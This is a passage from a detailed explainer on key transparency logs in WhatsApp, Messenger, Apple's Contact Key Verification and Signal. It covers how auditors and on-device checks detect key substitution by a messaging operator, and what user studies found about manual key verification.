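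Notifications seem to have stayed off by default as well. A Freedom of the Press Foundation guide that was online in July 2026 tells readers to turn them on by hand, though the guide may lag behind the app. The exception is Strict Account Settings, an optional mode that WhatsApp introduced in January 2026. The mode turns security notifications on and locks them, according to company support text quoted in MacRumors' *WhatsApp Launches Strict Account Settings for High-Risk Users* (2026). Meta's *WhatsApp Strict Account Settings* (2026) says the mode is for the few people who may face sophisticated attacks, such as journalists and public figures. They have to find it under the advanced privacy settings (WhatsApp, 2026). CONIKS also has strict accounts, in which the old key must sign the new one, but WhatsApp's published list of settings doesn't include that rule.

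Meta does not appear to have announced the key history check for either service by October 2026. In its Messenger post, it mentions only checking contacts' keys.

### A key swapped and put back

Without a history check, an operator can substitute a false key for an hour and then restore the real one. Suppose Bob's real key is version 3 in the log.

| Time | What the operator does | What the phones find |
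|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Lists Bob's own key | Checks by Alice and Bob pass |
| 09:10 | Enters a planted key as version 4 and sends it to Alice | Alice's phone starts using it |
| 09:20 | Reads Alice's messages and forwards them | Alice checks Bob; the planted key matches the log, so the check passes |
| 10:10 | Enters Bob's own key again, as version 5 | Alice's phone goes back to using it |
| 10:30 | Nothing | Bob runs a check; the latest key is his own, so it passes |

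The operator never shows two versions of the log, so comparing roots reveals nothing. It also never removes anything, so the auditor finds only permitted changes. If Alice had turned on notifications, she would have seen two key changes within an hour, which ought to make her ask Bob about his phone. Otherwise the only evidence is the leaf for version 4, which records a key that Bob's phone never generated. A history check on his phone would reveal that key, even months later. His phone might also detect that his version number had jumped from 3 to 5, if it had stored the old one, but the white paper doesn't list this among the app's checks.

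Bob could catch the attack by running a check on any contact between 09:10 and 10:10, because the app would look up his own key at the same time. But based on the white paper's description, a dishonest server that received his request could reply "pending", which the app treats as harmless, and then restore his key at the next epoch so that his second attempt succeeds.

Fischer and colleagues argue that verification deters WhatsApp from planting keys even if hardly anyone uses it, because the company could be checked at any time. They note that there is no public evidence that it has ever planted one. At present, the company has to avoid detection only while the planted key is in place. The deterrent would be stronger if phones regularly checked their own key histories, because a later check could also expose the attack.

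### What remains after an account is deleted

When Bob deletes his account, WhatsApp has to erase his keys from an append-only log. For every version of his key, including the latest, the server overwrites the data used to compute the leaf's hash with a constant value called a tombstone. The hash itself stays in the tree, because removing it would change the root and cause the append-only check to fail.

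WhatsApp also replaces the old keys of active accounts with tombstones after a retention period that the white paper doesn't specify. A phone can no longer recompute a tombstoned entry's hash from the data, so it has to accept the hash without checking it. To limit abuse, phones are meant to accept a tombstone only if every older entry is one too, so that the operator can't remove a single entry from the middle of a history.

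This rule would not preserve the evidence in Bob's case. The operator could tombstone versions 1 to 4 together and leave only version 5, Bob's own key. The auditor wouldn't notice, since the audit proofs contain only hashes, which would stay the same. Bob's phone would receive a history that starts at version 5, which would be suspicious only if the phone could tell that the retention time for version 4 had not yet run out. Any future history check will therefore have to run more often than WhatsApp clears old keys.

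Closed accounts remain a weak point, as they were in CONIKS, because no phone monitors them any more. WhatsApp's white paper does not describe anything like the permanent tree of closed accounts that Len and colleagues proposed.

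## How Apple and Signal moved checking onto the device

On WhatsApp, Bob's phone looks up his own key only when he opens a contact's page. Apple's and Signal's apps look up their user's own keys in the background, which fills the largest gap in WhatsApp's version. An iPhone also checks other people's keys automatically, but only if its owner has turned the feature on. Signal users don't seem to have to turn anything on, but they have to press a button to check each contact's key.

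### One signing key for all of Bob's devices

Apple released Contact Key Verification with iOS 17.2 in December 2023. Every Apple device has its own keys, so if Bob has a phone, a laptop and a tablet, the key directory lists three sets for him. An operator that wants to read his messages can leave those in place and add keys for a fourth device that it controls.

Apple added another key pair for each person, the account key, to help detect false devices. One of Bob's devices generates it and stores it in iCloud Keychain, which synchronises passwords and other secrets between his devices in a form that Apple cannot read. Each device uses the account key to sign its own public keys. The operator can still list a fourth device, but cannot produce a valid signature for it without replacing the account key. Bob's devices could detect the replacement because they all have a copy of the real key.

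CONIKS's strict accounts relied on a similar signature but were harder to manage. With Apple's system, Bob only has to sign in to iCloud on a new device to receive the account key. If he loses access to his devices, he can reset Contact Key Verification on Apple's website. But anyone who gets into Bob's keychain can sign a device of their own.

### From sign-in to self-check

Suppose Bob buys a laptop and Alice writes to him the same day. Apple describes the following steps:

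1. Bob signs in. The laptop generates its message keys and signs them with the account key from his keychain.
2. The key directory stores the keys and signatures, along with a note of whether Bob has turned on Contact Key Verification. It sends all of this to a separate transparency service, which maintains the log.
3. The transparency service issues a signed promise to add the change to the log within 48 hours, so Alice's phone can use the laptop's keys right away. Most changes enter the log within minutes.
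4. When Alice writes to Bob, her phone gets his keys from the directory and checks them against the transparency service's answer.
5. If that answer contained a promise, her phone later checks that the service kept it.
6. Each of Bob's devices periodically looks up Bob's own record and compares it with records that his devices keep in an encrypted database. Apple can neither read nor change that database.

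The signed promise serves the same purpose as CONIKS's temporary binding, which WhatsApp lacks. If Apple's service logs a planted key as promised, Bob's devices can find it. If it doesn't, Alice's phone has the signed promise that the service failed to keep. Either way, the attack may have been running for two days by then.

The encrypted database solves two problems that CONIKS left open. It lets Bob's new laptop read the results of his other devices' earlier checks. It also records that Bob has the feature turned on, which guards against a version of the trick with CONIKS's strict flag. The operator could falsely list the feature as off for Bob, so that Alice's phone stops warning her about his keys, but Bob's devices would find that entry when they next compared records. Alice might find out too, because her phone alerts her when someone she is messaging turns the feature off, according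 to Apple's *If you get an alert from iMessage Contact Key Verification*.

If a self-check fails, Bob gets a notification, a badge on the Settings icon and an explanation in his account settings. Apple does not say in its announcement how often the checks run or whether they cover older entries. If an operator listed a false device just after one check and removed it before the next, the log would still contain the evidence, but Bob's devices would find it only by checking older entries.

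### Log hashes inside encrypted messages

Self-checks don't help if the operator shows Bob one version of the log and Alice another. WhatsApp relies on Cloudflare to rule this out, while Apple has the phones compare their versions directly. A small percentage of iMessages carry a hash of the sender's version of the log, and the recipient's phone checks the hash against its own version. The phones also verify that Apple's most important logs only grow.

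If Alice's phone has the false version and she writes to Carol, whose phone has the true one, the operator cannot tell whether the message contains a hash and cannot change it, because the hash is in the encrypted part. The operator could change a hash that Alice sends to Bob, because it is already reading and re-encrypting that conversation. Alice's and Bob's conversations with other people therefore reveal the attack.

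Apple does not give the percentage. If it were 5%, a phone with the false version would have about a 50% chance of exposing the attack after 14 messages to people with the true version, and a 99% chance after 90.

*Signal and Ready to MINGLE* (Fasllija, Heimberger and Paul, 2026) describes a prototype of a similar exchange built into Signal's Android app. The exchange adds 119 bytes to each message that carries a hash. In a simulation of 12,000 users, with only 20% taking part and hashes on about 5% of messages, the phones had evidence of a split log within about five minutes.

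A real service has far more users than the simulation, and some of them talk to very few people. If Alice writes only to Bob and the operator intercepts their conversation, no hash from her phone reaches anyone unaltered. A phone that has had the false version since registration has nothing earlier to compare it with. Fasllija and colleagues concede that such an attack would not be detected immediately, but a hash that later reaches someone with the true version would expose it.

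### What opting in involves

Contact Key Verification works only for people who turn it on. Apple's *Use Contact Key Verification on Mac* explains that turning it on for one device turns it on for all of them. If Bob has an old iPad that cannot run the required software, he has to sign out of iMessage on it or remove it from his account. According to the Eclectic Light Company's *How you can now verify iMessage contacts* (2023), Bob must also use the same Apple ID for iCloud and iMessage, turn on two-factor authentication and iCloud Keychain, and have a passcode or password on every device.

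Even then, Alice's phone warns her about Bob's keys only if Bob has turned the feature on too. In a group chat, every member has to have it on. If a tenth of users had opted in at random, warnings would work for one pair in 100 and one five-person group in 100,000. The real rates would be higher because people such as a journalist and her sources are likely to opt in together, but warnings would still rarely work in large groups.

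Apple doesn't explain the rule. A likely reason is that someone who hasn't opted in may still use an old device that doesn't sign its keys, which would look like an attack. Apple required that warnings be "rare and accurate" and that users not have to watch for a sign that all is well. The rule addresses Melara's worry about false alarms, but it leaves most conversations without warnings unless most people opt in. A user who hasn't opted in also has no devices running the self-check, so an operator could plant a key in that person's record with little risk of detection.

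Apple says a warning can be caused by an unrecognised device on the contact's account, a fault in one of the user's own devices, a service outage or a sophisticated attacker. It suggests that Alice consider not messaging Bob until she has reached him by a secure call or in person. She can then select Verify Contact in the alert and compare codes with him. If the codes don't match, she should stop writing to him.

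### Why a verified contact stays verified

Comparing codes on WhatsApp confirms keys that change when Bob buys a new phone, whereas Apple's comparison confirms his account key, which stays the same.

Alice and Bob open the verification screen at the same time, and each device shows a short code. Apple credits the protocol behind the codes to the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay. In protocols of this kind, each device commits to a random number before it learns the other's, so an attacker gets one guess and cannot search for a planted key that produces the right code. This is why the codes can be short. If the codes match, Alice marks Bob as verified. Her phone saves a hash of his account key in her encrypted database and links it to his contact card.

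When Bob adds a tablet, the tablet signs its keys with the account key that Alice has verified. Her phone checks the signature, and Bob stays verified without either of them doing anything. If Alice replaces her phone, the new one receives the saved hash from the database. The verified mark applies to every phone number and email address on Bob's card and to group chats whose other members she has verified one by one.

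Large groups benefit most, since nobody has to repeat comparisons when a member replaces a phone. Each pair still has to compare codes once, but people can do this without meeting by publishing a verification code. A journalist can post hers on a website, and a source can paste it into the journalist's contact card before sending the first message, though the source then has to trust the website.

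If Bob's account key changes, everyone who has verified him sees an error. This happens when his phone number moves to another account. It can also happen when he resets his public verification code after a break-in, and his contacts then have to verify him again. They cannot tell from the error alone whether Bob or an attacker changed the key, which was also the weakness of CONIKS's default accounts.

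### How Signal's phones search the log

Signal announced automatic key verification on 11 August 2026. CyberInsider's *Signal adds auto key verification to detect encryption key tampering* reports that a limited group had been testing it since earlier that year. The log records a change whenever someone registers, re-creates an account, or gets a new phone number or username.

Yen (2026), in *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*, compares the log to a ledger with an index. Signal records changes chronologically and, after each one, publishes a new prefix tree of everyone listed so far. A phone can use binary search to find an entry without reading the whole log.

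Suppose the log has 100 entries and Alice's only one is number 37. The tree for entry 50 contains her but the tree for entry 25 does not, so she joined after entry 25 and no later than entry 50. The search continues with trees 38, 32, 35, 37 and 36, and ends there because Alice is in tree 37 but not in tree 36. That takes seven steps, and a log with a billion entries needs about 30. Signal's server does the searching and returns the data from every step so the phone can check the result.

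When Alice's phone searches a log of the same length, it follows the same steps as Bob's and reads the same entries. It therefore checks exactly the data that Bob's phone relied on and can skip the rest, whereas a CONIKS phone had to check every epoch. The real search is more complicated because people change their details more than once and the log may grow between Alice's search and Bob's.

Signal's lookups are also more private than WhatsApp's, because the app makes its requests without logging in, so they aren't tied to an account.

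### What Signal does by itself

The Signal app regularly looks up its own user's phone number and username in the log. This appears to be on by default, since Yen explains how to turn it off in the settings, under Privacy and then Advanced. But Trail of Bits (2026), a security company that audits Signal's log, describes it as a setting users can enable. The app also checks that all three auditors have signed the log within the past seven days. A dishonest server could therefore maintain two versions of the log for up to a week before phones started to show warnings.

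To check Alice's key, Bob has to open her profile, choose View Safety Number (Signal's name for the code two people compare) and tap "Verify automatically". If the check succeeds, he sees a green checkmark and the words "Encryption verified".

Yen writes that these checks, together with those of contacts and auditors, give "the same assurance" as comparing safety numbers. This is true only if Alice's phone keeps checking her record and at least one auditor outside Signal is honest. Even then, if the operator has planted a key for Alice and logged it, Bob's check will succeed, and the warning will come only when Alice's phone next checks her record. Comparing safety numbers would reveal the planted key at once.

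An operator might plant a key and later put Alice's own key back, as in the WhatsApp example. Yen writes that to catch this, Bob must look Alice up again and compare the answer with the earlier one. But the app automatically repeats only the check of its own user's record, so Bob has to return to the safety number screen himself. Few people are likely to do that for a contact they have already verified.

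It is not clear whether Alice's phone would find the planted key afterwards. Yen says the phone verifies her most recent record, which would be correct again by then. Trail of Bits says it checks that all keys stored for her account belong to her devices, and those keys might include the planted one.

### When Signal's check is unavailable

Bob's phone needs Alice's phone number to look her up in the log. It has the number if he used it to start the chat, if she is in his address book and lets people find her by number, or if she has made her number visible in Signal, where it is hidden by default. The log also contains usernames. The app checks its own user's username but doesn't let people check a contact by username, and Yen doesn't explain why.

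People who hide their phone numbers because they fear being targeted therefore can't rely on their contacts to run the check. Privacy Guides' *Signal Android Beta Has Support for Numberless Accounts* (2026) reports that an upcoming test version lets people use Signal without any phone number, so more people may soon be in this position. Unless Signal changes the rule, nobody will be able to verify those accounts automatically.

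The check also stops working if Alice changes her number, because Bob's phone still has the old one. Their chat remains encrypted with the same keys, but his phone can't distinguish a new number from interference by the server. An incorrect date or time on the phone can also block the check, much as Melara expected.

In all these cases, Signal's *What is Automatic Key Verification?* tells users to compare safety numbers, in person if possible. If the feature should be working but isn't, the page tells them to update the app and then send Signal a debug log. That makes sense for an ordinary fault, but it means users report the problem to the company whose directory the transparency log is supposed to check.

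A failed self-check produces a similarly mild message. According to Trail of Bits, a phone that finds an unexpected key under its user's name displays "Automatic Key Verification is currently unavailable for your device." The same message can appear for harmless reasons, such as a wrong clock, and Signal tells users that a missing or changing status "does not indicate a compromised chat". This avoids frightening people who are not under attack, but a user who is may conclude that the feature is temporarily not working.

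### The four services compared

The WhatsApp column below draws on WhatsApp's 2023 white paper, what Fischer and colleagues found in early 2025, and the later extension to iPhones. Several Messenger cells are empty because Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) covers the size of Messenger's log in some detail but includes little about what users see.

| | WhatsApp | Messenger | Apple | Signal |
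|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact check | The user, by opening the contact's page | Apparently the user; no public information on the steps | The device, once its user has opted in | The user, by tapping a button |
| Is owner monitoring continuous? | No; the app checks the user's own key only during a contact check | No public information | Yes, at intervals, for users who have opted in | Yes, at intervals, unless the user turns it off |
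| Is history covered? | No | No public information | Devices check that key logs only grow; no public information on checks of a user's own past keys | Unclear; published descriptions differ |
| Which users are included | All accounts, on Android and iPhone | One-on-one chats; the log covers every logged-in device | Users who opt in; warnings need both people | Users of recent versions; contacts only if the phone has their number |
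| Who audits | Cloudflare, and anyone who downloads the proofs | Cloudflare | Apple itself at launch | Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits |
| What happens on failure | "Pending", or advice to compare codes | No public information | An alert, then advice to compare codes | An "unavailable" message, then advice to compare safety numbers |

Only the background checks help people who never open a security screen. Signal runs the owner's check for them, but Apple does not, because users have to turn its feature on in settings. When two people have both turned it on, Apple offers more than Signal because their phones also check each other's keys automatically.

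### No figures on use

None of the four services appears to have published how many people use its feature. Apple has not said how many have opted in, and neither Meta nor Signal has said how many contact checks people run.

The size of Apple's log does not show how many people use Contact Key Verification. In its 2023 announcement, Apple reported more than two billion new entries a week, about as many as the largest web certificate logs had collected in four years. The feature was then available only in test versions for developers, so nearly all those entries must have come from people who had never turned it on. Apple evidently logs accounts whether or not their owners opt in.

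Commentators agree that few people compared codes by hand, but they don't cite data. The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit who Signal says you are* says "almost nobody" did. In TechFinitive's *Signal adds automatic key verification to help prevent Person-in-the-Middle attacks*, Adam Boynton of Jamf, which sells software for managing Apple devices, says "hardly anyone" ever used safety numbers.

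Apple could settle the question for its own feature fairly easily, because its key directory records every opt-in. Signal would find it harder. Its lookups aren't tied to accounts, so it could count the checks but not the people who ran them.

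## What outside auditors check, and what operation has shown

The companies don't say how often users check keys, but the auditors do much of their work in public. Cloudflare lists the latest epochs of the WhatsApp and Messenger logs on an open dashboard, and Trail of Bits has published the source code of its auditor for Signal. An auditor checks that each new tree follows from the old one by permitted changes, and it signs only one root per epoch.

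### Checking that the tree changed as permitted

The three-user tree from the CONIKS example, with Alice at 010, Bob at 011 and Carol at 110, is enough to show the first task. Suppose the service keeps old keys in the tree, as WhatsApp does, and Alice gets a new phone. The operator puts her new key in a new leaf at 001, in a part of the tree that was empty before. It sends the auditor the hash of the new leaf and two others: h01, which covers the old leaves of Alice and Bob, and h1, which is Carol's. The auditor computes two roots:

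- old root = H(H(empty ‖ h01) ‖ h1)
- new root = H(H(new leaf ‖ h01) ‖ h1)

The first must match the root the auditor accepted last time, and the second must match the root the operator has just published. Since h01 and h1 are the same in both lines, nothing else in the tree can have changed. If the operator had also replaced Bob's leaf, no single value of h01 would produce both roots.

McMillion and Linker (2026), in *Key Transparency Protocol*, an IETF draft, set out a fuller procedure. Their design lets the operator remove leaves as well as add them, so the auditor has more to check:

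1. The new timestamp is no earlier than the last one.
2. No position appears twice among the added leaves, or twice among the removed ones.
3. Each added leaf goes into an empty position, unless the operator is replacing the leaf that was there.
4. Each removed leaf really was in the tree, and stayed there for at least one "distinguished" entry, a reference point that phones use to compare their views of the log.
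5. The old root, recomputed from the proof, matches the one the auditor has on file.
6. The new root follows from the listed changes. The auditor can then sign.

Step 4 prevents an operator from adding a planted key and deleting it before the owner has had a chance to see it.

The auditor never checks with Alice. It sees a hash appear at position 001 and cannot tell whose it is. If the operator had generated the key itself, the auditor would do the same calculation and still sign. Yen makes the same point about Signal, where a fake key change looks legitimate to the auditors as long as the server records it correctly.

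Auditors of the log don't examine the app either, although an update could remove the check. Meunier and Galicer describe a separate arrangement for WhatsApp's web version. Since 2022, a browser extension has compared a hash of the code running in the browser with a hash that Cloudflare holds. This shows users that they have the published code, but they still have to trust that it isn't malicious. The extension also doesn't cover the phone apps.

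### Signing only one root

For WhatsApp, Cloudflare keeps a separate record for each epoch number so that two of its servers cannot accept different roots for the same epoch. It checks that the epoch numbers are consecutive and that no root appears twice, then adds a timestamp and signs the result.

This is quick, but checking the tree takes a lot of computation, so Cloudflare does it separately. It copies each proof to its own storage and marks the epoch as verified once the check is complete. An epoch with an improper deletion could therefore be in use for a while before Cloudflare found the problem. Anyone can repeat the check with a free command-line tool, which fetches an epoch and reports whether the signature and the proof are valid.

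Signal's auditors have more time, because the app accepts signatures up to seven days old. A service might want this because, as McMillion explains, an auditor that has to approve every change before users see it can easily hold up the whole log. The delay means a split log could go unnoticed for a week, but it also lets Signal's checks keep working when an auditor is offline for a few days, whereas WhatsApp's fail as soon as Cloudflare does.

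### How independent the auditors are

Cloudflare now audits WhatsApp, Messenger and Signal. The Next Web raised concerns about one company having this role for so many people's private messages, and presented Trail of Bits as the solution. Adding Trail of Bits does address this for Signal, whose app requires signatures from Cloudflare, Trail of Bits and Signal's own auditor. To show Alice and Bob different logs for more than a week, Signal would need both outside companies to cooperate, while WhatsApp would need only Cloudflare.

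Independent software also matters. Cloudflare's auditor for WhatsApp runs code from *akd*, the library Meta wrote for the log, so a mistake in the append-only check could affect both the log and its auditor. Trail of Bits wrote its auditor from scratch, using the specification, which makes a shared mistake less likely. Trail of Bits says that nobody pays it for the service and that it will publicly announce any reset of its auditor.

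In August 2023, Meta hired NCC Group, a security company, to review the shared library. Three consultants spent 20 person-days on the code over two weeks (Bakos Lang, 2023, *Public Report*). They found problems in version 0.9.0, and Meta put the fixes into version 0.11.0. A retest a few weeks after the review confirmed that all the findings had been fixed. The review is good evidence about the library as it stood in 2023, but it did not cover how WhatsApp operates the log from day to day.

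Apple began with internal auditing only and promised details of a public auditing strategy in 2024. It is unclear whether Apple has since opened its log to outside auditors. Even without an auditor, users have some protection because iPhones exchange log hashes, which can expose a split log.

### Three ways to run a log, and whom to trust in each

McMillion's draft architecture (version 09, June 2026) describes three deployment modes. In all of them, Alice's phone still has to check her own entry.

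| Mode | Who runs the log | What Bob has to assume | What an outside company learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact monitoring | The operator | Alice's phone, and the phones of people who look her up, keep checking | Nothing, as there is no outside company |
| Third-party auditing | The operator | The operator and the auditor don't collude | The number, order and rough timing of changes |
| Third-party management | An outside manager | The operator and the manager don't collude | Names, keys and how often people look them up |

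With contact monitoring, if Bob's phone receives a key that entered the log very recently, it must check later that the key is still there. Either a planted key stays long enough for Alice's phone to find it, or Bob's phone detects that it has been removed. The app must also guard against a split log, by comparing roots with other phones or by requesting the server's root over an anonymous connection. A server that can't identify the requester can't reliably choose the version that person has seen before. Comparing roots between phones works only if the comparisons eventually connect all users, because the server could otherwise give each isolated group its own log.

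Third-party auditing saves Bob's phone most of this work. WhatsApp, Messenger and Signal all use a form of it. WhatsApp and Messenger use Meta's library, while Signal built its system on an earlier IETF draft. Apple's system at launch was closer to contact monitoring.

In third-party management, an outside company stores the log and answers queries, while the operator decides who may look up whom and signs each new value. McMillion recommends this mode for software that keeps no lasting memory, such as a web page. Without a stored copy of earlier roots, the software can't check whether a new root contradicts them. The drawback is that the outside company learns nearly everything the operator knows.

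Several auditors can also sign jointly, in which case the draft requires a majority of them to agree. Otherwise, with four auditors and a threshold of two, one pair could sign Alice's version and the other pair Bob's. Under a majority rule, any two groups of signers share at least one auditor, but the protection only works if that auditor is honest. If two signatures out of three are enough, a single corrupt auditor can sign one version with the first honest auditor and another version with the second. Signal prevents this by requiring all three signatures, but any one auditor can then halt the feature by staying offline for more than a week.

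Neither IETF draft is a finished standard, but the architecture draft is further along. Slides for the IETF's 125th meeting record that it had passed the working group's last call, and a June 2026 copy of the group's page, IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)*, lists it as having consensus and waiting for its write-up. It has kept changing since then, and version 11 is dated 1 November 2026. The protocol draft, which contains the auditor's procedure, reached version 06 a day later and is still under discussion in the group.

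### What went wrong in live auditing

The fullest account of an auditor at work is *Auditing Key Transparency*, a talk at the 2025 Real World Crypto conference by Galicer, Meunier and Lewi, two engineers from Cloudflare and one from WhatsApp. Their slides compare what they had planned with what happened.

WhatsApp's log was supposed to publish a new root every 30 seconds. During one incident it stopped, and key changes piled up. The resulting proofs grew to six times their usual size, more than the team had provisioned for, and verification slowed. Cloudflare resumed signing after the incident. The team also found it hard to replay signatures, because each contains the time Cloudflare made it.

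According to the slides, neither the log nor the auditor had become corrupted up to that point. This claim comes from the people who run both, and it concerns the log's integrity, not whether every key in it belonged to the right person. The incidents show that ordinary faults can stop the auditing of a log this large, so if an app treated every missing signature as an attack, its users would soon learn to ignore the warning.

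CONIKS had no procedure for recovering from a damaged log. Galicer and colleagues outline one:

- restore the log from a backup, or restart it from the last good state or from nothing
- agree on a fresh start with the auditor
- tell the public
- release a new version of WhatsApp

Restarting a log is risky because a new log that starts with only the latest keys omits evidence of any key that the operator planted and then removed. Without safeguards, an operator could hide an attack by claiming a fault and starting again. McMillion's draft therefore has phones finish checking the old log up to its final root, and requires that everyone receive the same final root. A service that moves to the new log gradually has to keep the old one available long enough for people who have been offline to check it.

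The talk also gives reasons why so few organisations audit key logs. The technology is new and few people understand its guarantees, the existing systems differ from one another, and checking the largest logs is expensive or too slow on an ordinary computer. WhatsApp's proofs have been public since 2023, so auditors don't need permission to check them.

### No public record of a caught substitution

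No deployed key log appears to have publicly caught a key substitution. Fischer and colleagues found no public evidence that WhatsApp had attempted one, and neither Meta's account of the Messenger log nor the descriptions of Signal's mention a case. Signal's feature has been generally available only since August 2026, so its record is short.

One would expect this whether the operators were honest or had attacked a small number of people who never checked. The log preserves evidence of a planted key, but only the owner's phone can recognise the key as false. Web certificate logs, by contrast, list domain names publicly, so a researcher can search them for suspicious entries without waiting for the owner.

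An attack might not become public even if someone detects it. A Signal user may mistake the app's mild "unavailable" message for an ordinary fault, and a user who reports an unknown key may be unable to prove that it wasn't their own.

### Deterrence in numbers

Fischer and colleagues argue that the mere possibility of a check deters an operator. How strongly it does so depends on how many people the operator wants to attack.

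Suppose each target independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of running a check that exposes the attack. Nobody has published the real figure. One target misses the attack with probability 0.999, and *n* targets all miss it with probability 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| People attacked | Chance that at least one catches it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
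| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

An operator that tried to read everyone's messages would almost certainly be caught, but one that tried to read only a single journalist's messages would go undetected 999 times out of 1,000.

The table also shows how little the clean record proves. If an operator had carried out 100 separate attacks on one person each, there would still be a 90% chance that nobody had noticed. That chance would fall to 5% only after about 3,000 attacks. If just one in ten people who caught an attack managed to make it public, it would take about 30,000 attacks for the chance of no public report to fall to 5%.

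Deterrence also requires the operator's expected loss from exposure to exceed the value of the attack. With one target, the expected loss is a thousandth of the damage from exposure, so that damage must be more than 1,000 times the value of the target's messages. A company that depends on its reputation might well meet that condition when the target is an ordinary customer, but not when the target is a dissident whose messages a government badly wants to read.

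A high chance of detection does not guarantee deterrence. Suppose each person attacked adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection, and the operator's loss from exposure is 1,200 times the value of one person's messages. Attacking one person then carries an expected loss of 1.2 times the gain. Attacking 1,000 people carries an expected loss of about 760 against a gain of 1,000, so a calculating operator would go ahead despite a 63% chance of being caught. This assumes that the loss from exposure is the same in both cases. I expect it to be far larger with 1,000 victims, but deterrence depends on that difference as well as on the chance of detection.

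### Choosing people who don't check

The table assumes that the operator cannot tell who is likely to check. An average checking rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that every user checks occasionally, or that 1% of users check a tenth of the time and the other 99% never do. If the operator picks targets at random, the table holds in both cases. If it can recognise the 99%, it can attack any number of them with no chance of detection.

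WhatsApp's operator may be able to recognise many of the people who are unlikely to run a contact check, because the server can see who runs each check and could keep a record of everyone who has ever run one. The record would not have to predict future checks perfectly to reduce the operator's risk of being caught. If people with no recorded checks have a 1 in 100,000 chance of running one during the attack, the chance of being caught after attacking 1,000 of them falls from 63% to 1%. Until WhatsApp extended automatic checks to iPhones, the operator could have avoided them by choosing pairs of iPhone users.

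A dishonest operator could use Apple's record of who has turned on Contact Key Verification to see whose devices are not checking keys. Signal can learn less from its server because lookups aren't tied to accounts, though it could still try to recognise a phone by its network address.

The assumption that targets check independently is also doubtful. Suppose the 1,000 targets belong to ten organisations of 100 people, and in each organisation either everyone checks or nobody does. That leaves only ten separate chances of detection, and the probability of catching the attack is again about 1%.

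Operators can't always choose whom to attack, however. An operator who wants a particular journalist's messages has to attack that journalist, who is probably more likely to check than most people. The operator can still wait until she has just checked, and keep the attack short.

Automatic owner monitoring raises the odds of detecting an attack far more than persuading a few more people to check keys manually. If Alice's phone has a 90% chance of finding a planted key by itself, an attack on her alone has only a 10% chance of staying hidden, even if she has never opened a security screen. To avoid detection, the operator would have to find people whose phones are not checking, such as those who have turned the feature off, run an old version of the app or left their phone in a drawer.

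## What studies of users found

Automatic monitoring matters because people do badly when they have to check keys themselves. Researchers began showing this in laboratory experiments in 2016, before any large messaging service had a transparency log. Some participants never found the comparison screen, some compared the codes wrongly, and some compared them correctly but misunderstood the result. Fischer and colleagues later interviewed people about WhatsApp's automatic check, which removes the comparison, though users still have to find the screen and interpret the result.

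### An attack on 28 students

*When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (Schröder, Huber and colleagues, 2016) describes a live key substitution attack on 28 computer science students at the University of Vienna. Each student received an Android phone with Signal installed and chatted with "Bob", a researcher in another room. After the first two tasks, the researchers used a third phone to intercept the students' messages and replace the keys with its own. The next message failed to send, and the app reported that Bob's key had changed. In the instructions, the researchers asked the students to verify Bob's identity and told them they could call him into the room at any time.

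That hint came out of a pilot with six people from the researchers' own groups. None of them had managed to compare keys, mostly because they didn't know what "verify" was supposed to mean. In the main study, the numbers fell at each step:

- 28 students noticed the error and opened it.
- 24 read the text, while the other four tapped "Accept" straight away.
- 20 reached the screen that showed the two keys.
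- 7 compared the keys correctly with Bob.
- 3 of those 7 concluded that there had been some kind of attack.

The screen showed two long strings of letters and digits with no instructions. One student said, "ok, those are keys, but what am I gonna do with them?"

Of the 21 who failed, 13 believed they had succeeded. Six thought accepting the new key verified it. Four had met Bob or asked him questions about himself and his messages. These checks showed that he was Bob but could not reveal an attacker in between, because the attacker would pass on Bob's real answers. One took the presence of the keys as proof, and another asked Bob whether he thought the chat was secure.

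The remaining eight either were unsure whether they had verified Bob or knew they hadn't. Five of them correctly guessed from the circumstances that somebody was intercepting the conversation, without comparing anything. More students detected the attack this way than through the procedure designed to reveal it.

These students had more warning than many victims would. If the operator plants a key before two people first write to each other, the phone has no earlier key to compare it with and shows no error. But only one of the 28 students had used Signal before, and Signal has since replaced that screen. The sample is also so small that, even if it had been a random sample of users, 7 successes in 28 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 13% and 43%.

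### Finding the screen

Herzberg and Leibowitz ran a broader test in 2016, with 39 people from varied backgrounds who used WhatsApp, Viber, Telegram and Signal. Everyone first heard an explanation of end-to-end encryption, but only 13% completed the check. After further instruction, about three quarters succeeded, and the check took them about 70 seconds on average.

Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues thought the earlier paper gave too little detail to show how much the instruction had helped, so they designed an experiment to test this (*Is that you, Alice?*, 2017). They used flyers near a university campus to recruit 36 pairs of friends. In each pair, one friend had to send the other a credit card number, using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger in turn. Both had to make sure they were really talking to each other and that nobody else could read the messages.

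Twelve pairs received only general information about threats. The other 24 pairs also read slides explaining that someone could intercept their traffic and that both partners needed to see the same "key". The slides didn't say where in the app to find the key.

The average success rate was 14% without the slides and 79% with them. Only two of the first twelve pairs found and completed the check. The others made video calls or asked questions that only their friend could answer, similar to what some of the students in Vienna had done. These are sensible ways to expose an impostor, which was a threat the participants knew about. Most of them had never heard of an attack in which the friend is genuine but someone in the middle is reading the messages.

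Success also depended on the app's design. With the slides, 96% of pairs succeeded on Viber, 79% on WhatsApp and 63% on Messenger. Viber led users through an in-app call and displayed the code while they talked. Messenger displayed two keys and gave users no easy way to pass them on. The paper originally reported that the apps also differed in how long people took to find the check, but USENIX's *Errata Slip* (2017) corrects the calculation and reports that the difference was not significant.

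On average, pairs needed 3.2 minutes to find the check and another 7.8 to complete it. At 7.8 minutes each, the 4,950 comparisons in Meta's 100-person group would take more than 640 hours, though people would presumably speed up with practice. Participants complained that the codes were long and took shortcuts. On WhatsApp and Messenger, many sent the code through the app itself, where a dishonest server could change any digits sent as text.

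The same team then modified Signal's interface, partly because the check took too long. The version that Vaziripour, Wu and colleagues tested in *Action Needed! Helping Users Find and Complete the Authentication Ceremony in Signal* put a red bar in every unverified chat and offered separate instructions for phone calls and meetings. With it, 90% of participants found and completed the check, compared with 30% of those who used the ordinary version.

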